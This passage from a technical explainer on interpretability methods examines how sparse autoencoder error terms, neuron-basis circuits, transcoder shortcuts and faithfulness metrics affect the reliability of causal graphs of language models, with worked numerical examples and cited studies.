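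Some of the harm appears easy to avoid. An ordinary SAE is trained only to reproduce the activation. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes end-to-end training, which instead minimizes the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the SAE. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports that combining the two objectives for just the last 25 million training tokens reduced the increase in prediction loss that the SAE causes by 20% to 50%.

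Several other corrections, including a linear adapter, gave similar improvements, and combining them didn't add much, which suggests that they all fix the same easily corrected fault. A linear adapter is unlikely to have taught the dictionary many new features, so the result is fairly good evidence that SAEs cause part of the damage themselves. But at least half of the loss remained, and when tested against known concepts, the features did better in some cases and worse in others.

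### The predictable part of the error

Engels and colleagues split the error into two parts by fitting the linear function of the activation that best predicts the error. They call the prediction the linear error and the remainder the nonlinear error.

The two-number example shows why the division might be useful. The dictionary misses x₂ entirely, so the second number in the error always equals x₂, and a linear function predicts it perfectly. The first number comes from the encoder's offset. It equals x₁ until x₁ reaches 1 and then stays at 1, so no linear function matches it exactly. The missing direction therefore ends up in the linear error, and at least part of the encoder's mistake ends up in the nonlinear error.

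In SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, linear functions predicted 15% to 72% of the error's variance, averaged over its coordinates, and for most SAEs they predicted 70% to 95% of the variance in its squared length. Larger SAEs reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly as smaller ones did, which makes it less surprising that many SAEs in a row could fail to capture the same thing.

If the linear error contains more missed features than the nonlinear error, a new SAE should learn it more easily. Engels and colleagues tested this on one SAE in Gemma 2 9B, whose error was roughly half linear and half nonlinear, by training new SAEs on each half. The new SAEs left 54% of the linear half unexplained and 59% of the nonlinear half. Features learned from the linear half also scored about five percentage points higher on an automated interpretability test. The differences are in the predicted direction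 but small, and neither half was easy to learn.

Next, they kept the same dictionary but used a slower, more accurate search for the feature strengths. The total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed, so poor encoding is unlikely to be its main source, despite what the two-number example might suggest. Features from the SAEs on the previous layer's attention and MLP outputs predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error, so a small part of it has identifiable causes upstream.

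On ordinary text, both parts increased the model's prediction loss roughly in proportion to their size. This doesn't answer the commenter's question about verb agreement, because one part could still account for most of the error terms' effect on a particular task.

In 2026, Shi and colleagues reviewed these results and drew narrower conclusions. An average over coordinates gives low-variance and high-variance coordinates equal weight, so it may not equal the predictable share of the whole error. Predictable structure may not consist of interpretable features. The nonlinear error is what remains after one linear prediction, so it could contain several different things.

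### Improving the dictionary

For someone with an influential error node, the obvious first step is to try a larger dictionary. Shi and colleagues quote a formula that Engels and colleagues fitted to SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B:

unexplained share of variance = 0.186 + 2.708 · n^(−0.317)

Here n is the number of features. The formula gives about 31% for 16,384 features and 22% for a million, so making the dictionary 64 times larger removes less than a third of the error. Extrapolating the curve suggests that the error never falls below 18.6%, however large the dictionary. The nonlinear error stayed about constant as these dictionaries grew, so the reduction came from the linear part.

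Allowing more features to be active at once also reduces the error, but a smaller error doesn't guarantee better features. In an artificial example, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) compares a trained SAE with one that has exactly the right directions. When both are limited to fewer active features than the data contain, the trained SAE reconstructs better by mixing several true features into one, so choosing the SAE with the smaller error would mean rejecting the correct dictionary.

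A causal graph can misrepresent what the model does even when the reconstruction error is zero. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many SAEs can perfectly reconstruct an activation that varies along a single direction, some with features nearly perpendicular to it. For example, two features along (0.2, 0.98) and (0.2, −0.98), each with strength 2.5, add up to (1, 0). A graph built on this dictionary would have no error node here, but removing one feature would change the activation to (0.5, 2.45), which points in a very different direction.

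A new dictionary should therefore shrink the error and also reduce the error node's effect on the metric. The features that take over that effect should behave as their labels predict when someone changes them.

### A second dictionary for the error

Training a second SAE on the first one's error preserves the original features and their labels. The activation becomes

x = first reconstruction + second reconstruction + remaining error

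*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) uses this method to adapt a general SAE to a specialized domain. The general SAE stays frozen, a second SAE is trained to reconstruct the first one's errors on text from that domain, and the final reconstruction is the sum of their outputs. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds more SAEs, each trained on the error that remains after the previous ones. For the agreement graph, one could train the second SAE on sentences with relative clauses.

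The method works best when the error comes from features the first SAE missed. If the error comes from the first SAE's mistakes, the second may learn features that describe those mistakes and correspond to nothing in the model. The figures of 54% and 59% also suggest that the method would leave much of the error unexplained, at least on general text.

As with a single SAE, anyone who edits features in such a graph has to take the error from the unedited run, because otherwise the second SAE may partly undo the edit.

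### Neurons, which leave no remainder

An MLP layer's output is exactly the sum of each neuron's value times a fixed vector, plus any constant bias, so decomposing it into neurons leaves no error term. Researchers had mostly avoided neurons because they believed neurons were uninterpretable. Many also believed that graphs of neurons couldn't be as small as graphs of features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues trace this second belief partly to a poor comparison. Earlier studies had used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output as "neurons", but these coordinates line up with the residual stream's arbitrary axes. The actual neurons are in the wide layer before the output, where the nonlinear function acts on each one separately.

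They compared these choices on Llama 3.1 8B, using the four agreement tasks from Marks and colleagues. For each task, they scored nodes on 300 pairs of sentences and kept the highest-scoring ones. They then tested the resulting graph on 40 new pairs by replacing all the other nodes of the same kind with their averages. Graphs of true neurons were about 100 times smaller than graphs of output coordinates that performed equally well.

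With integrated gradients, the neuron graphs still needed somewhat more nodes than the SAE graphs. With RelP, the difference disappeared, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. Ablating those neurons also removed nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. Neurons were also competitive with SAEs in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and using SAEs with 65,000 features instead of 16,000 made little difference in the smaller model.

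The SAE graphs could include error terms as single nodes. If anything, this favored the SAEs, so the neurons did better than a tie suggests.

With this method, readers don't have to wonder what is inside an error node, but they have a long list of neurons to interpret instead. Arora and colleagues also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this one, the method found 257 influential neurons, after the researchers had excluded 12 neurons by hand from all their graphs. They then selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Their explanation leaves out the other 234.

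The group labels are also imprecise. One of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group promotes words ending in "un". Since many neurons are polysemantic, a neuron's description may not apply to the sentence being analyzed.

Still, the groups did much of what their names suggest. Changing the values of the neurons in each group except "state" altered the model's answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. On most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

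Even so, Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete graph has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. It has even more edges. In their test on the agreement tasks, they needed about 100,000 edges to preserve over 80% of the model's performance.

A mixed graph could use neurons only where they help most, by replacing the features and error term of one MLP output with that layer's neurons. The nodes would still form a coherent set, because each neuron can be set independently. The residual stream errors, which matter most for verb agreement, would remain. Avoiding them requires leaving the residual stream out of the graph and letting edges skip layers, but then the graph no longer shows what information the stream holds between layers.

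## Judging a finished graph

People who publish a graph usually report how much of the model's performance remains when they disable everything outside it. If the graph contains error nodes, part of that performance comes from vectors that nobody has interpreted, so a graph that explains almost nothing can score as well as one that explains a lot.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Let m(M) be the average value of the metric when the full model runs on a set of inputs. Let m(C) be the average when researchers set every node outside the graph C to its mean over the dataset, and m(∅) the average when they do this to every node. Marks and colleagues then define

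faithfulness of C = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness of C = faithfulness of M \ C

Here M \ C is the set of nodes outside the graph. The ideal faithfulness is 1, and the ideal completeness is 0 because the rest of the network should be unable to do the task on its own.

Neither faithfulness nor completeness is enough on its own. Suppose the metric is min(1, a + b), and both nodes are at 1 in the full model and at 0 when ablated. A graph that contains only a has a faithfulness of 1, but so does the rest of the network, because the graph omits b, which is a backup for a. If the metric is a × b, the same graph has a completeness of 0, which is ideal, because ablating a removes the behavior. But its faithfulness is also 0, because a has no effect without b.

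Ablated nodes keep their average values, and Marks and colleagues take a separate average for each token position. Information that is the same in all the sentences therefore remains even if the nodes that carry it are not in the graph. A faithfulness of 1 means that the graph carries the differences between sentences that matter for the metric, though it may still need the average values of the ablated nodes to do the task.

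The two-number example shows what error nodes do to these scores. If the dataset consists of the clean input (1, 0) and the patch input (4, 2), the feature's average strength is 1.5 and the average error is (1, 1). On the patch input, the faithfulness scores for two different metrics are:

| Nodes kept | Metric 2x₁ + x₂ | Metric x₁ × x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Feature and error | 1 | 1 |
| Feature only | 0.75 | 0.27 |
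| Error only | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The table also gives the completeness scores. For a graph with only the feature, completeness is the score in the "error only" row.

Suppose the dictionary's feature never turns on. The error is then the whole activation. A graph consisting of only that error node explains nothing, but it gets perfect scores, with a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

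### Scores for the agreement graphs

Marks and colleagues tested their graphs on sentences they hadn't used to build them. With error nodes included, about 100 nodes in Pythia-70M and 500 in Gemma-2-2B accounted for most of the performance. With graphs built from neurons instead, it took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to account for half.

This comparison favors the features because each error node counts as a single node and the "neurons" were coordinates of activations rather than true MLP neurons. Marks and colleagues therefore also scored the graphs without some or all of their error nodes. Removing the residual stream errors severely degraded the model's performance and limited how well a graph of any size could perform. Removing only the attention and MLP errors did less harm.

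The completeness results are more reassuring, because ablating just a few of the graph's nodes eliminated the model's performance on the task, even with all the errors left in place. The errors alone are therefore not enough to perform the task. Getting the same effect with neurons required ablating hundreds of them in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

The graphs the researchers interpreted are much smaller than the ones with high faithfulness scores. The 86-node Pythia graph and the 223-node Gemma graph for relative clauses both have a faithfulness of 0.21, and error terms account for some of that.

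The evaluation also skipped the first third of each graph, because early nodes mostly respond to particular words and the test sentences contained different words from the ones used to build the graphs. This makes the test fairer, but the scores don't cover the earliest features, such as those for individual nouns.

These scores also don't test the arrows, because ablating the nodes outside a graph leaves every connection among the remaining nodes intact, including those the graph has no arrow for. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested graphs of attention heads and MLP layers. Keeping all the outgoing connections of the chosen nodes raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the connections the search had selected.

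Even a graph that passes the stricter test may be one of many. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, varying how common the copied words were. The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but circuits found with one kind of word generally worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits recovered at least 99% of the performance. They didn't study features, so it is unclear how far these results apply to SAE graphs.

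### An average that describes few sentences

A replication of the Gemma test measured faithfulness separately for each sentence, using a graph of about 1,000 nodes for agreement across a relative clause. Many scores were far below 0 or above 1. Most of these came from sentences where the full model gave the two verbs nearly equal probabilities, which made the formula's denominator, m(M) − m(∅), close to zero.

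When the researchers kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 sentences on which the model strongly preferred the right verb, mean faithfulness fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The graph worked well on about half of these sentences and failed almost completely on the others, so few scored near the mean.

Marks and colleagues define faithfulness by averaging the metric over sentences and then dividing, while the replication divided for each sentence and then averaged. These can give very different scores. Suppose m(∅) is 0 on two sentences. On the first, the full model scores 8 and the graph 4, a ratio of 0.5. On the second, the full model scores 0.5 and the graph 1, a ratio of 2. The mean of the ratios is 1.25, but the ratio of the means is 5/8.5, or 0.59. The published definition is therefore less vulnerable to unstable sentences, though any average would have hidden the two clusters. The replication also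 chose its nodes by attribution patching instead of integrated gradients, so it doesn't show that the original scores were too high.

### Using a graph to repair a classifier

A graph with unexplained errors can still be useful. Marks and colleagues showed this with SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), a method in which a person reads through a graph's features and removes those that shouldn't matter for the task.

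Researchers trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses using biographies, but all the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifiers largely learned to detect gender. The graph for the Pythia classifier had 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. For the Gemma classifier, they judged 43 of 46 irrelevant. They set the irrelevant features to zero and tested the classifiers on a balanced set of biographies, where 50% accuracy on gender means the classifier ignores it.

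| | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 67.3% | 82.3% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| SHIFT, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
| Neurons removed using balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 65.1% | 84.3% |
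| Trained on balanced labels | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

The retrained classifiers are the most informative about the error terms. They were retrained on the same biased data, so any gender signal left in the network, including in the error terms, could have brought the problem back. The problem hardly returned, so in this case the error terms apparently held little information about gender that a simple classifier would pick up.

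This is good evidence that the features in the graph could be used to change the classifiers' behavior. It is weaker evidence that the graph explains that behavior, because SHIFT uses only the list of features, not the arrows. Gender is also easy for people to recognize in a feature's examples. If an unwanted signal had been in the error terms, the person reading the graph would have had no feature to remove.

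### Scores that count errors against the graph

Ameisen and colleagues score an attribution graph using a random walk backwards from the output. At each node, the walk follows an incoming edge, chosen with probability proportional to the absolute value of its weight. Embeddings and errors have no incoming edges, so every walk ends at an embedding or an error. The replacement score is the probability that it ends at an embedding.

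The completeness score is the share of incoming edges that don't come from error terms, with each node's edges weighted by the node's influence on the output. Higher values are better. The score is unrelated to the measure that Marks and colleagues call completeness.

Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from a feature and 20% from an error, and the feature gets 75% from an embedding and 25% from another error. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The completeness score gives the output a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.8, so it is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75)/1.8, or about 0.78. A path that traces back through features to an error gets partial credit for completeness but none for replacement.

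On a prompt ending "interviews are available via", where the next word is "telephone", a cross-layer transcoder graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. A graph from single-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. Longer chains in the second graph would produce this pattern of similar completeness but lower replacement. If 78% of the input at each step avoids errors, 61% of the influence remains after two steps and 37% after four.

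Pruned nodes count as errors, so pruning a graph to make it readable lowers these scores. For a prompt about an acronym, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. The simplified diagrams in published case studies leave out even more. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score these diagrams because they often omit parts that are necessary but uninteresting.

A useless dictionary would score badly here, even though its error terms can give it perfect faithfulness. But these scores describe the replacement model, so they can't show whether the original model works the same way.

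### Changing the original model

Ameisen and colleagues test a graph by changing features in the original model and comparing the results with the graph. In one case study, Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59. The graph has one path for the last digit of the answer and others for its approximate size. When the researchers suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the rest of the last-digit path weakened, the features for size stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. Suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 made it answer 91. Both answers still began with 9, as one would expect if the paths are separate.

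In broader tests on 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and recorded how much the later features changed. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. A feature's influence on the output predicted the effect of ablating it better than its strength or its direct edge to the output did.

The third test compared the whole replacement model with the original. The researchers made the same change in both, held attention patterns fixed, and compared the effects in later layers. One layer after the change, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew from layer to layer. The replacement model's responses were less accurate in size than in direction, especially with larger dictionaries. The researchers suspect that the fixed rescaling divisors cause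 the errors in size.

A claim about neighboring layers deserves more trust than one about a chain that spans the network. The agreement in the case studies is a fairly lenient test, because the researchers usually changed several features at once and reported the range of layers where the change had the largest effect.

### Several steps turned into one

Cross-layer transcoders can reconstruct a model perfectly and still misrepresent the steps of its computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at ICML in 2026, shows this in a toy model whose mechanism is known.

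According to an earlier account of the experiment, the model has four inputs, each 1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The first MLP layer computes the two XORs, and the second combines them. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and it reproduced both layers exactly without using any features in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. Single-layer transcoders instead found the two steps that the model actually uses.

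Since there is no reconstruction error, a graph from this cross-layer transcoder would have perfect replacement and completeness scores. Training encourages the shortcut because the penalty is smaller when an early feature writes to later layers than when new features activate there. The penalty depends on the length of all of a feature's write vectors concatenated. If one feature has four write vectors of length 1, their concatenated length is 2, while the lengths for four separate features would add up to 4.

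Something similar may happen in language models. In Gemma-2-2B, graphs from a cross-layer transcoder attributed nearly all of the output to features in the first two layers, while graphs from single-layer transcoders spread it evenly across layers. The two kinds of graph also differed on how the model recites the MIT software license, where "sell" follows "sublicense, and/or". The single-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features made the model write "selling" instead, and in an invented license it shifted the model's predictions toward similar forms, such as "publishing" and "printing". The cross-layer graph had no such features and looked like pure memorization. Nobody knows the true mechanism, so the cross-layer graph could still be more accurate.

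Even if a graph's outputs are always right, its steps matter when somebody intervenes on an intermediate result. Overwriting the two XORs in the toy model changes its answer, although the cross-layer graph has no arrow from them to the answer. Merging layers is sometimes correct, however, because models do amplify the same concept in consecutive layers. The researchers suggest penalizing the writes to each layer separately, or letting features write only to the next few layers. When someone tried the first idea on a Qwen 3 model, the distribution of active features across layers changed little.

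### A feature the model doesn't have

Single-layer transcoders can also misrepresent the layer they imitate. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained them to imitate a layer that takes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input. When trained on random vectors, the transcoders found the right solution, with one feature for positive and one for negative values of each coordinate. Olah then made 5% of the training vectors identical, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere, and the transcoder learned a feature for that vector. Using one feature instead of three lowers the sparsity penalty, but the layer doesn't treat this vector differently from any other.

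The reconstruction is still accurate, but the predicted effects of changes are wrong. Suppose the new feature's strength is max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), and it writes this value to the first three outputs. On the repeated input, it correctly produces (1, 1, 1). If x₁ rises to 1.1, the true output is (1.1, 1, 1), but the feature gives (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). A graph would show each of these outputs depending on all three inputs.

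To fix this, Olah proposes training the transcoder to match both the layer's output and its response to small changes in its input. In the toy model, this removed the false feature but left some of the others slightly distorted. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and raises two difficulties. A transcoder might match the responses artificially, using features that barely activate. In a real model with superposition, some of the layer's responses are side effects of features sharing neurons, so matching them all may be undesirable.

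### Features that switch on and off

A graph can be accurate for small changes and wrong for the larger ones that researchers usually make. Li found that in SAEs that keep only the k strongest features, zeroing one feature usually changes which features the next SAE selects. Reducing a feature's strength by a tenth changed the selection in only 19% to 25% of cases.

Updating the selection improves predictions of the features but can worsen predictions of the output, because the old error term no longer fits. On 4,893 interventions in an agreement task, Li compared the predicted and actual changes in the model's preference for the right verb. The mean error was 0.146 with the original selection and 0.285 with the updated one. Predicting no change gave a mean error of 0.237. A graph therefore needs separate tests of its accuracy on features and on the output.

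For a handful of interventions, running the model again avoids the problem. With 48 interventions at one token on a data-center GPU, exact recomputation took 2.93 milliseconds, compared with 10.3 for Li's updated graph. The effects of ablating many features at once are harder to predict. With 16 features ablated together in one Pythia-70M pair, the updated selection lost its advantage and did slightly worse than the original, even at predicting features.

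### When the worse circuit scores higher

Faithfulness may also pick the wrong graph. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of the same size, made of components and the connections between them. They measured faithfulness by how close a circuit's output probabilities were to the full model's. They called one circuit better than another if it matched the model's own answers more often on new prompts. (One of the tasks used correct answers instead.)

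Four automatic search methods produced the circuits. On four tasks with pretrained language models, ranking by faithfulness placed the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method, when excluded signals were replaced with values from other prompts. Across all four methods, the rate was 18.0% with values from other prompts, 27.6% with averages and 41.2% with zeros. With values from other prompts, the losses in agreement were mostly small, averaging 0.9 to 2 percentage points.

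Geng and colleagues attribute the wrong rankings to what they call context distortion. The parts of a circuit still compute during the test, but some of their inputs are artificial, which may affect one circuit less than another. The researchers selected 100 wrongly ranked pairs and restored the original values of some excluded signals. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, both on the prompts used to choose which signals to restore and on new ones. In 60 of them, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough.

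Faithfulness still has some value, since it ranked the better circuit higher more often than not. The standard of comparison is also debatable. Agreement on the top answer and closeness of probabilities are different goals, and Geng and colleagues measured both with parts of the network disabled. The restoration experiment supports their explanation, although they allowed up to 50 attempts per pair. It would be useful to know how often the same restorations spoil a correct ranking.

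They didn't test graphs with features. But ablating an error node changes the inputs of everything after it, so the problem could well be worse in those graphs, especially for errors in the residual stream.

### What to ask for

It is most useful to request three faithfulness scores on the same data: one with all the error nodes, one with none, and one with the error nodes alone. If the errors alone score nearly as high as the whole graph, the features explain little. If the features alone score well, the errors hardly matter for the task. In the product example, these two scores are 0.27 and 0.45, and the remaining 0.27 depends on the features and errors together. Marks and colleagues report the first two kinds of score, and their completeness test with the errors left in place is close to the third. Each average should come with the spread across individual inputs.

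A report of a graph's score should also name the ablation used. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that an ablation supports a claim about its own effect on the prompts tested, but doesn't single out one circuit as the mechanism. If the score drops sharply when ablated nodes are set to values from other inputs instead of averages, the choice of ablation may be producing part of the result.

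A reader should check the nodes for overlaps, such as a layer listed beside its own features, or a residual stream node with an edge that bypasses it. When nodes overlap, the graph's description needs to specify which of them stay fixed during an intervention, because the arrows are otherwise ambiguous.

Anyone publishing a graph also needs to say what happens to the error terms when another part of the graph changes. They may keep their recorded values, as in attribution graphs, or respond to changes upstream, as in the SAE graphs of Marks and colleagues. If every feature in a graph has an effect of exactly zero, the code has probably recomputed the error after each edit. If the errors are held constant, predictions about distant effects need to be tested in the original model.

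Finally, researchers should intervene on groups of nodes as well as single ones. Ablating nodes one at a time misses backup nodes that compensate for the ablated one, and when nodes work together, the sum of their individual effects can be far from their joint effect. In a good joint test, researchers state their prediction in advance and compare the chosen group with random features of similar strength. To test a claim about a sequence of steps, they should change only the intermediate result, because the true circuit and the shortcut would then give different results.
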